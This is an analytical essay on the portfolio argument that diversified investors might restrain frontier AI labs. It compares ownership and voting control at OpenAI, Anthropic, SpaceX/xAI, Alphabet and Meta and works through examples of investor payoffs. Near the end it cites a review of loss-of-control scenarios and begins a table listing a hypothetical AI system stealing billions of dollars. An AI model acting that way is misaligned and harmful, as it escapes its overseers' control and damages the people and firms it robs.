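# Who Owns the Frontier AI Developers, and Whether Investors Will Restrain Them

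## The argument that diversified investors should oppose reckless AI racing

Frontier AI developers, or labs, are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They compete to release stronger models sooner. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the labs to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI said they agreed, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry's biggest names sound the alarm* (2026). Whether the labs' investors would help them slow down or push them on is a question for corporate governance, the study of how shareholders direct companies. Some writers in that field give a hopeful answer, the portfolio argument. They argue that because large investors own small pieces of almost everything, a catastrophe caused by one company would damage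 their other holdings, which gives these investors a selfish reason to prevent it.

### Shares, diversification and the universal owner

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. It gives its holder a claim on profits and on the proceeds of a sale of the company (economic rights), and normally a vote on directors and major decisions (voting rights). Companies can allocate these rights in different proportions, so a founder entitled to a tenth of the profits may hold most of the votes.

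Diversification means spreading money over many holdings so that no single failure does much harm. Its standard theory, modern portfolio theory, dates to a 1952 paper by Harry Markowitz and distinguishes two kinds of risk. Firm-specific risk, such as a factory fire, averages out across holdings. If a portfolio holds 500 companies in equal weight and their firm-specific risks are independent, those risks cause only 1/500 of the variance they would cause in a one-company portfolio. Systematic risk, such as a recession, affects all 500 companies together, so adding another company doesn't reduce it.

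An externality is a cost of a company's decision that falls on others rather than on the company. The law professor Madison Condon, in *Is Climate Change an Externality?*, traces the idea to the economist Arthur Pigou, who observed in 1920 that market prices left such harms out and proposed a tax equal to the harm. The owner of a polluting factory has a financial reason to want the cost counted only if they also own something the pollution damages, such as the farms downstream.

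Robert Monks and Nell Minow, two American writers on corporate governance, first used the term "universal owner" in 1996 for an investor whose holdings are so broad that its returns depend more on the whole economy than on any one company. *The Emergence of Fiduciary Capitalism* (Hawley and Williams, 1997) reported that by the 1990s, pension funds, mutual funds and similar institutions already held more than half the shares of the 1,000 largest American corporations. Universal owners hold a cross-section of everything they could invest in, and *Towards a Fiduciary Capitalism Perspective on Business Ethics* (Hawley, 2011) concluded that their long-term interests largely coincide with those of the economy. *Universal Owners*, from the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, explains that one company's externalities raise costs for the investor's other holdings through clean-up costs, insurance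 premiums, taxes and input prices.

### How the reasoning ran for climate change

Big investors were pressing oil companies to cut emissions, which looked odd if shareholders want each company to earn as much as it can. Condon (2021), in *Externalities and the Common Owner*, explained the pressure as financial self-interest. Suppose an investor owns a fraction *a* of a polluting company and a fraction *b* of everything else. If restraint costs the polluter *L* and spares the rest of the economy damage worth *D*, the investor gains whenever *bD* is greater than *aL*. For an investor who owns only the polluter, *b* is zero, so restraint always loses money.

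Condon's worked example is BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, which holds stakes in Chevron and Exxon. She assumed that BlackRock forces each company to cut emissions by 40%, and that each share price falls by 20% as a result, which reduces the value of BlackRock's holdings by $6.3 billion. To estimate the benefit, she used William Nordhaus's DICE model, a standard model of the climate and the economy. She ran it once as things stood and once with 1% of industrial emissions removed each year until 2100. With a century of damages discounted at 7% a year, the avoided damage to BlackRock's portfolio was worth $9.7 billion, for a net gain of $3.4 billion. Condon calls the calculation an oversimplification, and the gain would disappear if the true benefit were a little over a third smaller than the model's estimate. Still, the example shows that an investor can have purely financial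 reasons to want a company it owns shares in to earn less.

Those reasons do not always lead investors to want what the public wants. If all oil companies pump less, the price of oil rises and the companies keep the extra money, which Condon compares to a carbon tax that the producers collect. Investors who own shares in competing companies, known as common ownership, may value the higher price as much as the cleaner air.

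Condon compares lost profits with avoided damage, while Jeffrey Gordon of Columbia Law School begins with risk in *Systematic Stewardship* (2022). (Stewardship is investors' use of votes, meetings and public pressure to influence the companies they hold.) A diversified fund has already shed firm-specific risk, so research into single companies does little for its clients, and its stewardship team is more useful when it reduces systematic risk. Gordon proposed three targets: climate change, financial stability and social stability. He answered the common ownership objection by arguing that avoiding harm to the whole economy helps employees and consumers as well as shareholders, whereas a cartel helps shareholders at the expense of the other two groups.

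The finance scholar Martin Schmalz is not persuaded. In *Common and Universal Ownership*, he points out that if managers serve the portfolios of their most influential shareholders, they will do so whether that means weaker competition or cleaner air, so nobody can consistently believe in one effect and deny the other. Gordon's reply addresses the purpose of stewardship, but Schmalz's objection concerns the influence that stewardship relies on. An investor strong enough to make rival labs slow down together would also be strong enough to make them charge more.

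### Shareholders who care about more than money

Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales proposed a different theory in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017). They observe that shareholders have moral preferences and may accept a lower return to avoid doing harm. Their example is a retailer that sells high-capacity gun magazines. Its owners could donate the profit to gun control, but not selling the magazines may prevent more deaths per dollar. When a company can avoid a harm more cheaply than its shareholders can undo it, Hart and Zingales think the company should follow its shareholders' wishes, and they suggest using votes to learn what those wishes are.

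For AI, the two versions can differ widely. The financial version counts only damage that reaches the portfolio. Schmalz notes that the biggest asset managers hold shares in all kinds of listed companies, but not in private farmers in Pakistan, workers or the environment. A portfolio also cannot lose more than its whole value, however many people die. DT Next's *Future-proofing* describes research by the economist Charles Jones, who asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI wipes out humanity, using spending against COVID-19 deaths as one guide. He found that at least 1% of GDP a year was justified in almost every scenario, with an average of 8% across his simulations. Those figures depend on the value of lives, most of which share prices do not reflect. The shareholder welfare version can include that value, but it requires knowing what shareholders want. *Shareholder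 Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) points out that fund managers vote on behalf of savers with little insight into their preferences.

### The argument for AI in five premises

Applied to AI, the financial version has five premises, and the conclusion fails if any one of them does.

1. A reckless race costs the economy more, in expectation, than it earns investors as a group.
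2. Diversified investors bear that cost.
3. Those investors own the developers.
4. Their shares give them influence over speed and safety.
5. They would use that influence.

Ownership bears most directly on premises 3 and 4. The other premises depend on how dangerous the race is, where the losses would fall, and what fund managers are willing to do.

"In expectation" in premise 1 means averaged over the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The race should be compared with a slower path to the same technology, so only the benefits of having AI sooner count in its favour. Suppose racing makes the stock market worth a fraction *g* more if all goes well, but adds a probability *p* of a disaster that destroys a fraction *d* of the market's value. A holder of the whole market loses from the race when (1 + *g*)(1 − *pd*) is less than 1. If *p* is 5% and the disaster is total, racing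 has to add about 5.3% to the market's value to break even. If the disaster destroys a fifth of the market, racing has to add about 1%.

Nobody has a firm figure for *p*. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, respondents put the chance of a catastrophic outcome above 5% for each of 24 AI risks, and above 10% for five, even if companies and governments adopt cost-effective precautions. The paper acknowledges that some biases may inflate these estimates, which agree with those on forecasting platforms only to within a factor of ten. The estimates also cover the danger of AI in general, though respondents named race pressure among the factors that make the worst risks more likely. The claim that labs race faster than is in their joint interest is better supported. Each lab gains from arriving earlier and bears only part of the danger that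 its speed adds, a gap that *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the hazard externality. Investors can also lose without a catastrophe. *The AI investment race*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, models the boom as a contest in which the winner takes most of the market, and finds that firms invest too much relative to what society gets back.

Premise 2 is in tension with premise 1, though it seems easy to defend because diversification doesn't protect anyone from an economy-wide disaster. The surest way to show that the expected harm from a race is enormous is to count deaths and the loss of humanity's future, but most of that harm falls on people regardless of what they own. So the more the argument relies on extinction, the smaller the share of the harm that investors bear through their investments.

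Diversified investors also already depend on AI doing well. Marta Khomyn, an academic in Adelaide, estimated in October 2026 that about 44% of the value of an S&P 500 index fund depends on how well AI does, in CNA's *Anthropic's record US$2 trillion stock market listing highlights growing risks* (2026). NDTV's *AI's Wobbly House Of Cards Puts Markets And US Economy At Risk* reports that the S&P 500 has gained nearly $33 trillion since late 2022, mostly from companies tied to AI. On 14 September 2026, the first trading day after Amodei's call to slow down, the Nasdaq 100 fell 1.7% in early trading and an index of chip makers fell 6%, according to The Straits Times. Those falls do not refute premise 1. AI companies would bear the cost of a slowdown while everyone else shared the safety, so their shares ought to fall even if the premise is true, and some of the selling may have been a response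 to the warnings themselves. But a fund manager who pushed for restraint would see the losses immediately and might never be able to point to the gains.

### Who has applied it to AI, and what they would have to do

Some investors were making parts of this argument by 2023. In November of that year, Norway's sovereign wealth fund was telling company boards to take the "severe and uncharted" risks of AI seriously, according to Bloomberg's *'AI Blowback' Angst Grips ESG Fund Managers Who Bet Big on Tech*. In 2025 the British pension fund Railpen explicitly used the language of universal ownership, calling the issues system-wide and saying that its own improvements would not be enough to bring about the change that universal owners need. A paper summarised in Altiorem's *AI in your portfolio* describes many AI risks as systemic and impossible to diversify away. It cites the view of Majority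 Action, an American shareholder advocacy group, that investors must make up for weak regulation by expecting more of companies. In 2026 Amundi, a large French asset manager, set out what investors can ask of AI developers. This work is all fairly recent and limited. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Role of Investors in AI Governance* (2026), which drew on roundtables with 62 institutional investors and on 60 interviews, found that the field of AI governance pays little attention to investors.

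Railpen commits to monitoring and engagement, and Amundi to dialogue. Both fall far short of making a lab give up its lead, and premise 5 requires something closer to that. Many investors deal with danger by adjusting what they will pay. Brad Gerstner, whose firm Altimeter Capital co-led Anthropic's latest private funding round, responded to the September alarm by saying "The market knows how to price risk" (quoted in the Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*). Even if it does, pricing risk does not restrain the labs. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models investors who each price their exposure to a common loss and take its probability as given, although their combined decisions determine it. The portfolio argument requires an owner large enough to treat that probability as something it can change.

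Frederick Alexander argues in *Shareholder voting must account for systemic risk* that fiduciary duty, the legal duty to act in clients' interests, may oblige a fund to consider systemic risk when it votes. But in the United States, interpretations of that duty are narrowing, and Majority Action's *AI Stewardship in Motion* (2026) blames this and political scrutiny for investors' slow response to AI. Condon adds that one asset manager may run a technology fund and a whole-market fund whose clients want opposite things, a conflict that a pension fund with a single pool of assets avoids. Even Gordon, replying to two critics in *Systematic Stewardship: It's Up to the Shareholders* (2023), acknowledged that present institutions and politics limit how deeply asset managers can engage with the sources of systematic risk.

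The facts behind premise 3 changed in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its shares in June and Anthropic listed in November, and an analyst at the advocacy group Better Markets expected broad index funds to own Anthropic within weeks, according to Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat*. Such ownership could matter a good deal if it came with influence. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which models two competing firms, finds that they can sustain a slower pace more easily if they take any of society's losses into account. Influence from diversified owners is one conceivable way to make them do so.

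Premise 4 is a separate matter, because a fund can hold shares in a company and have almost no say in how it is run. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) explains that a trust can appoint four of Anthropic's seven directors and the founders effectively control the other three seats. Courts will not give investors the missing influence either. James McRitchie, a shareholder in Meta, argued in a Delaware court that directors whose shareholders are mostly diversified owe them a duty that covers their whole portfolios, but the court declined to impose one. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024), the court outlined ways for a company to take on such a duty voluntarily. Only the people who control a company's board and votes can choose to do that.

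## Who holds the shares and who holds the votes

Index funds, which buy every company on a list such as the S&P 500, usually in proportion to its size, own much of the stock of Alphabet and Meta. Frontier developers are often described as owned by founders, employees, venture funds and business partners, and not by index funds. That description fits OpenAI fairly well, but it is out of date for SpaceX and Anthropic and was never true of Alphabet or Meta. If it were accurate for all five, the portfolio argument would fail at its third premise, because the diversified investors it relies on would own no part of the labs. The fourth premise, influence, is doubtful at all five companies, because founders or special bodies hold the deciding votes.

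The five companies divide economic and voting rights as follows. The figures for SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta indicate the size of the gap between economic ownership and voting power, but they are older and current holdings will differ.

| Developer | Date | Economic stakes | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | After the March 2026 funding round (estimates) | Microsoft about 23%, OpenAI Foundation about 22%, SoftBank about 13% | The foundation appoints and removes the directors |
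| Anthropic | 19 November 2026 | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, the seven founders 12.6% | The founders cast about 61% of general votes; a trust elects four of the seven directors |
| SpaceX (xAI) | Before the 2026 merger and listing | Elon Musk about 42% | Musk, with about 79% of votes |
| Alphabet (Google DeepMind) | End of 2024 | Larry Page and Sergey Brin about 6%, public investors most of the rest | Page and Brin, with about 52% of votes |
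| Meta | April 2025 | Mark Zuckerberg about 14%, public investors most of the rest | Zuckerberg, with about 61% of votes |

### Alphabet and Meta

Neither Google DeepMind nor Meta's AI laboratory has publicly traded shares of its own. Each belongs to a listed parent, so an investor who wants a stake in DeepMind also has to buy a stake in Google's search and advertising business.

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Class A shares carry one vote each, class B shares carry ten, and class C shares, which date from 2014, carry none. Alphabet reports that Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 87% of class B shares at the end of 2024, which gave them about 52% of all votes. Those shares made up only about 6% of the company's stock.

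Meta has only the one-vote and ten-vote classes, and Mark Zuckerberg owns almost all of the second. If a founder owns a fraction *s* of a company in ten-vote shares and everyone else holds one-vote shares, the founder's fraction of the votes is 10*s* / (10*s* + 1 − *s*). Zuckerberg's stake in April 2025 was about 13.6%, which gives him 61% of the votes. He keeps a majority as long as *s* is above one-eleventh, or about 9.1%. Page and Brin can keep theirs with a smaller stake because nearly half of Alphabet's stock has no vote. The founders of both companies still have to keep some money invested in them to keep control.

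Vanguard and BlackRock, which run the largest index funds, each held more than 5% of the class A shares of both companies in 2025. The portfolio argument is about owners like these, but they cannot win a vote that the founders oppose. At Meta, Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, so he would win even if every other shareholder voted against him.

Meta's record on child safety shows how a controlling founder bears some of the cost of a bad decision, but a much smaller share than his share of the votes. For years, activist shareholders tried to raise the issue at annual meetings and the company pushed back. In August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about child safety, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. If Meta pays the whole sum and Zuckerberg's stake is still what it was in 2025, he would bear roughly $2.5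 billion of it and the other shareholders about $15.5 billion.

### SpaceX and xAI

Before February 2026, xAI fit the common description, with Elon Musk, venture funds, sovereign wealth funds and a few technology companies as its main owners. SpaceX then bought xAI with SpaceX shares, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. xAI's owners therefore received about a fifth of the combined company. They now hold shares in a company that also runs a rocket and satellite business, so those who think xAI is moving too fast have no separate xAI shares to vote.

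SpaceX also had outside shareholders more than a decade before its June 2026 listing allowed index funds to buy its shares. In 2015, Google and Fidelity, a large American fund manager, together paid $1 billion for just under 10% of the company.

Musk's control rests on shares with extra votes. Before the merger, SpaceX reported to the Federal Communications Commission that he held about 42% of its equity and about 79% of its votes. The merger and the listing changed both numbers but didn't disperse control. The Straits Times describes the listing as having concentrated power with Musk. The gap between equity and votes is narrower here than at Alphabet. A 42% owner bears a large part of whatever SpaceX loses, but Musk also has enough votes to ignore the other shareholders.

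### Anthropic's five classes of share

Anthropic separates voting power from financial stakes more than any of the other companies. It has five classes of common stock, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes based on the prospectus, the disclosure document a company files before selling shares to the public.

| Class | Who holds it | Vote | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders, executives and others | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
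| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires one | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven founders formed, called Founder LLC (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Limited matters only | No |

Only Class A and Class N shares are worth money, and the two classes have equal claims on it. By this measure, the largest owners that Anthropic names are two of its competitors, Amazon and Google. Amazon owns 14.6% and Google 13.4%, all of it Class N, according to the final prospectus figures in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Reports of 14.7% and 13.7% come from the preliminary filing, which Anthropic made before it raised the price and sold more shares.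 Amazon also holds notes that can convert into stock under certain conditions, and full conversion would raise its stake to 23.6%.

Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter* reported that, in that preliminary filing, Amazon's 14.7% of the company made up 33.9% of Class N. Class N, which has no ordinary vote, is therefore about 43% of Anthropic's stock (14.7 divided by 33.9).

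Anthropic's seven founders together own about 12.6% of the company after the offering. Financial Express lists between 237 million and 241 million shares for each founder, for a total of 1.67 billion. Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, which implies about 13.3 billion shares outstanding. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026) also puts the founders' stake at 12.6%. Options and stock awards make up only about 1% of the founders' shares.

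Other reports put the founders at roughly 10% because they use a fully diluted share count, which treats options, stock awards and convertible notes as if they were already shares. *Anthropic’s 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026) estimated this count at 16.9 billion in June, based on the company's disclosure that the 846.8 million shares it had put into a charitable fund were 5% of the total. Anthropic sold roughly 1.4 billion new shares in November, to the public and in a private sale to technology companies, which brings the count to about 18.3 billion and the founders' stake down to about 9%. The difference in share counts also explains why some reports value Anthropic at $1.1 trillion and others at $1.5 trillion at almost the same share price.

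### The single share that outvotes the public

Anthropic's one Class F share always carries 50.1% of the general vote, however many Class A shares the company issues. Libnanews' *Anthropic* explains that the share's weight is recalculated for each vote to keep that proportion. The founders also vote their own Class A shares, which give each of them about 1.6% of the total. Together, the founders cast about 61% of the general vote with 12.6% of the equity.

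No single founder controls the Class F share. Each of the seven founders, including the chief executive, Dario Amodei, has one vote inside Founder LLC. A majority decides, so any four can direct the share, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out, though some decisions need more than a simple majority. If the founders cannot agree, the share generally follows the votes that Class A holders cast, subject to a quorum. A split among the founders is therefore one of the few situations in which outside investors could decide the outcome.

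Zuckerberg has to keep about a tenth of Meta to retain his voting majority. Anthropic's founders face no such minimum, because Class F votes do not depend on how much stock they own. According to *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), all seven have made a legally non-binding pledge to give away 80% of their Anthropic equity. If they fulfilled the pledge today, they would own about 2.5% of the company and still direct a majority of the general vote.

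*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* (Weinberg and Pau, 2026) reported in August, citing two people familiar with the plan, that the supervoting power was meant to protect the founders from outside shareholders. In its prospectus, Anthropic justifies the arrangement by saying the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission." The share structure leaves founders free to pursue either safety or speed, and their choice depends on their incentives.

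The arrangement ends if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 consecutive days. The company then takes back the Class F share 450 days later, without paying for it. Class A holders would then decide the general vote, but they still could not replace the directors quickly, because at that point Anthropic's board splits into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. Only about a third of the board would come up for election in any year.

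### The trust that appoints most of Anthropic's board

According to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors since February 2026, although one of the four seats needs an additional approval. A general shareholder vote fills the other three. One of the trust's five places for trustees was empty when Anthropic filed its prospectus. Shareholders, including the founders, do not elect the trustees, who choose their own successors by majority vote after giving notice to a committee of the company's board. Trustees serve one-year terms that they can renew without limit.

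Anthropic intends the trustees to have no financial interest in the company and to bring expertise in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trustees. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that they cannot dismiss the chief executive or veto a model release. But they can replace four directors, and the board can then do both. Replacing directors over a disputed release would be slow and very public.

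Those directors have legal room to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives that purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The trust is meant to choose directors who will balance these considerations.

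The trust's independence has been disputed since it began. In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), the trust's designers described a safeguard for investors that would let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trust. The required majority would grow over time. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that Anthropic had not published the details, so outsiders could not tell whether the trust could do anything that stockholders disliked. Anthropic has since disclosed far more. With their new votes, the founders hold about 61% of the general vote, so no supermajority of that vote is possible without them. Outside investors are therefore less able to override the trust than they were in 2023, and the trust has more reason to stay on good terms with the founders.

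The founders also have a formal link to how the board fills its seats. Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, whose rules class it as a "controlled company" because the trust can elect a majority of its directors. It may therefore skip some requirements for independent committees, and it has used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and one of the seven founders, on the nominating committee. That committee also receives notice of new trustees.

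### Who else owns Anthropic

Founders, staff, venture funds and partners owned most of Anthropic before the listing and still do. It has more than 400 venture investors, none with more than 5%. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Lightspeed and Menlo, two of its better-known backers, each hold less than 2%. The company's charitable fund holds a larger stake than any of these investors.

The common description leaves out the diversified investors who had already bought in. The funding round Anthropic announced in September 2025 included Fidelity, funds affiliated with BlackRock and a Canadian pension plan (Anthropic, 2025). Singapore's sovereign wealth fund GIC has invested more than $4.5 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. Most of these investors hold thousands of other assets, so an economy-wide catastrophe would hurt them in the way the portfolio argument describes. But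 unlike index funds, they each chose to buy Anthropic, presumably because they expected it to grow.

The listing lets index funds buy shares, but few are available at first. Anthropic and its founders sold about 1.1 billion shares to the public, or about 8% of the stock, including the extra shares that the underwriting banks took up. More will reach the market as existing holders sell. Class N shares generally turn into Class A when a partner sells them to an unrelated buyer, so if Amazon sold its entire stake to index funds, those shares would gain votes. The Class F share would still carry 50.1% of the votes. Even if index funds bought every Class A and Class N share, they could not elect any director whom the founders and the trust together opposed.

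### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a subsidiary that capped what investors could earn. In a recapitalisation in October 2025, the subsidiary became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group, and its investors exchanged their capped claims for ordinary shares with no cap. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest early backer, received about 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The foundation also received a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

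New funding has since shrunk those stakes. When a company sells new shares worth *R* and is worth *V* afterwards, the buyers own *R*/*V* of it and everyone else's percentage falls by that proportion. OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion in the round that closed in March 2026, according to Your AI Reference's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO at $965 billion valuation* (2026). The buyers therefore received about 14.3%, and existing owners who didn't invest kept 85.7% of their earlier percentages. That reduces the foundation's stake from 26% to about 22% and Microsoft's from 27% to about 23%.

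SoftBank, the Japanese technology investor, owned about 11% of OpenAI at the end of 2025. The funding round would have cut that to about 9.4%, but SoftBank committed another $30 billion for 3.5%, which raised its stake to about 13%. Amazon committed $50 billion for nearly 6%, with part of the money due only if certain conditions were met. Nvidia committed $30 billion, and Microsoft also took part. These figures are estimates, and shares that OpenAI gives to staff would dilute every holder slightly further.

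None of this weakened the foundation's control, because it alone appoints the directors of OpenAI Group, and can remove them, whatever the size of its stake. Microsoft may own slightly more of the company but cannot elect any directors. OpenAI has no equivalent of Zuckerberg or Musk either, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, received no shares in the recapitalisation.

The foundation also has more direct power over safety than Anthropic's trust does. One of its committees oversees safety and security across OpenAI and can order the company to take precautions, including halting the release of a model. The attorney general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, made this power a condition of not opposing the recapitalisation. The company's directors must also set aside shareholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, these protections are stronger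 than any a diversified investor could hope to win with a shareholder vote.

At the time of the recapitalisation, nearly all of the OpenAI foundation's directors were also directors of the company they were supposed to oversee, though the settlement with Delaware called for more separation within a year. The foundation also holds a stake worth roughly $190 billion at the March valuation, so it gains from the company's success as any other shareholder does, and its charitable plans depend on that gain. Anthropic's trust, by contrast, owns nothing of value in Anthropic, so a higher share price does not enrich it.

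The law professor Jesse Fried and his co-author Idan Reiter are sceptical of both arrangements. They call such bodies "mission guardians", meaning people who can override investors for the sake of a company's purpose. Fortune (2026) reports that only three companies have ever installed them in a for-profit structure: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. Fried argues that OpenAI's 2025 restructuring did not solve the underlying problem. The best-known example of that problem came in November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, which it had the right to do. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Microsoft offered them jobs, and Altman was back within five days. Neither the staff nor Microsoft had a vote. So a body with full formal control can still lose to people whose cooperation the company needs, and those who prevailed here had a lot of money at stake in OpenAI.

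Fan and Nguyen, two law professors who examined the governance of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, propose that the law should require AI start-ups to have a board-level safety committee. OpenAI's foundation has one, and Anthropic's board now has a safety and risk committee, but the companies chose these arrangements themselves.

The common description of ownership fits OpenAI best, though it leaves out the controlling owner, a charity. The company is private, so an ordinary index fund that tracks listed shares cannot buy it directly, and employees, venture funds and business partners hold most of the stock. OpenAI said its March round also raised more than $3 billion from individuals through banks, and that exchange-traded funds run by ARK Invest, an American fund manager, would hold its shares. ARK picks its own investments, so these are not index funds, but people can buy them as easily as any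 listed share.

### Mistral and the Chinese developers

Mistral, the leading French developer, is private. Its owners are its founders, its staff, venture funds and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines, which bought about 11% of the company for €1.3 billion in September 2025.

Ownership varies more among Chinese developers. DeepSeek grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, and according to company records from early 2025, Liang Wenfeng, who founded both, controlled about 84% of DeepSeek. The start-ups Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, has been public for years and has many foreign funds among its shareholders, but a partnership of its senior managers has the right to nominate a majority of the board.

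## How the same decision looks to three kinds of investor

Real owners hold a mix of assets. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and also runs a large retail business, while a BlackRock index fund may hold Alphabet, Meta and hundreds of companies that have little to do with AI. Comparing three simplified investors makes it easier to see which holding creates which incentive. A one-lab owner holds shares in a single lab and nothing else. An all-labs owner holds an equal fraction of every lab and nothing else. A whole-market owner holds an equal fraction of every company, including the labs.

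Schmalz sorts real shareholders into similar groups: undiversified owners, owners of several competitors and universal owners. In preliminary research on S&P 500 companies with a single class of share, he and two colleagues found that most owners were broadly diversified, but that the largest and most powerful ones often held just one company or several competitors. Investors who resemble the whole-market owner are therefore common, but they may not have the most influence over managers.

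### A worked example

An investor's gain from a decision is the sum, over all companies, of its share in each company times the change in that company's value:

G = s₁ΔV₁ + s₂ΔV₂ + … + sₙΔVₙ

Here *s* is the fraction of a company that the investor owns, and Δ*V* is how much the decision changes the company's value. When the outcome is uncertain, Δ*V* is the expected change. Condon's comparison of lost oil profits with avoided climate damage is the same sum, with the companies sorted into two groups.

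Suppose each of the three investors has 10% stakes, and Lab A can release its next model sooner by cutting its safety tests short. Speeding up would raise Lab A's value by an expected $100 billion. Of that, $70 billion would come from winning rival labs' customers, which economists call business stealing. An investor who has stakes in all the labs would gain nothing from that $70 billion. Speeding up would also add a 1% chance of an accident that leaves the labs unharmed but destroys $8 trillion of other companies' value, an expected loss of $80 billion.

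| Companies | Expected change in value | One-lab owner | All-labs owner | Whole-market owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A | +$100bn | +$10bn | +$10bn | +$10bn |
| Rival labs | −$70bn | 0 | −$7bn | −$7bn |
| All other companies | −$80bn | 0 | 0 | −$8bn |
| Total | −$50bn | +$10bn | +$3bn | −$5bn |

The size of an investor's stakes doesn't affect whether they gain or lose. Someone with 0.001% of every company would also lose, but only $500,000, which may be too little to justify a campaign to change Lab A's decision.

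The whole-market owner breaks even when the expected damage from speeding up equals the labs' joint gain of $30 billion. If an accident would do $8 trillion in damage, this happens when speeding up raises the probability of an accident by 0.375 percentage points. If it adds less risk than that, the whole-market owner wants Lab A to go ahead, as the other two investors do. Releasing a few months early may add much less.

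A faster Lab A also buys more chips and rents more data centres. Suppose this raises the value of chip makers and cloud companies by $60 billion. The whole-market owner also owns 10% of those companies, so its $5 billion loss becomes a $1 billion gain and its break-even probability triples to 1.125%, even though the accident is as likely and as harmful as before. This holds only if the $60 billion is new value. If chip makers earned it by charging other companies more, those companies' losses would cancel it out in the owner's portfolio.

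### How much of the damage reaches the portfolio

The example assumes that the whole-market owner holds 10% of every damaged company. Kahan and Rock (2022), in *Systemic Stewardship with Tradeoffs*, point out that real universal owners hold less than this. They own mostly listed companies, so they have little stake in restaurants or law firms, and American institutions hold larger fractions of American companies than of foreign ones. In the example without the chip and cloud gain, the owner is worse off only if at least $3 trillion of the $8 trillion loss falls on companies in the portfolio. Companies can also pass losses on to people. In Kahan and Rock's example, a drought raises food prices, so shoppers pay for damage that shareholders would otherwise have borne.

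Competitors can also undo the benefit of restraint. Kahan and Rock point out that in Condon's BlackRock example, other oil producers could pump more when Exxon and Chevron cut back, which might wipe out the portfolio's gain. The same problem arises if shareholders persuade Lab A to keep its safety tests and a rival then shortens its own. If the rival's shorter tests restore more than 62.5% of the danger and create no new value, the whole-market owner has given up more than it saved.

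Legal liability could in principle make the one-lab owner care about the accident too. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, a 2025 paper on frontier AI, examines whether labs could pay damages of about $20 billion, most or all of which insurers could feasibly cover. At a 1% probability, the expected cost to Lab A is $200 million, against a gain of $100 billion. Shareholders also cannot lose more than their shares are worth. If Lab A is worth $1 trillion and a court takes all of it, the expected cost is $10 billion, and the one-lab owner still gains $9 billion. For the whole-market owner, damages that Lab A pays to other companies in the portfolio only move money from one holding to another.

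### An accident that costs a few percent of output

There are few published estimates of what AI catastrophes would cost, but they allow a rough test of the invented $8 trillion figure. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a review of 130 works for the safety organisation Apollo Research, found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Only 12 were concrete enough for the team to estimate their cost. It based some estimates on comparisons with past events and others on its own simple calculations, and it did not estimate how likely any of the scenarios was.

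The table below gives each scenario the same 1% probability as the accident in the example and compares its expected cost with the labs' $30 billion gain, leaving out chip and cloud companies. The last column shows how much of the cost would have to fall on companies in the portfolio before the whole-market owner lost money.

| Scenario | Estimated cost | Expected cost at 1% | Fraction that companies must bear |
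|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system steals billions of dollars | $3bn | $0.03bn | Even all of it is too little |
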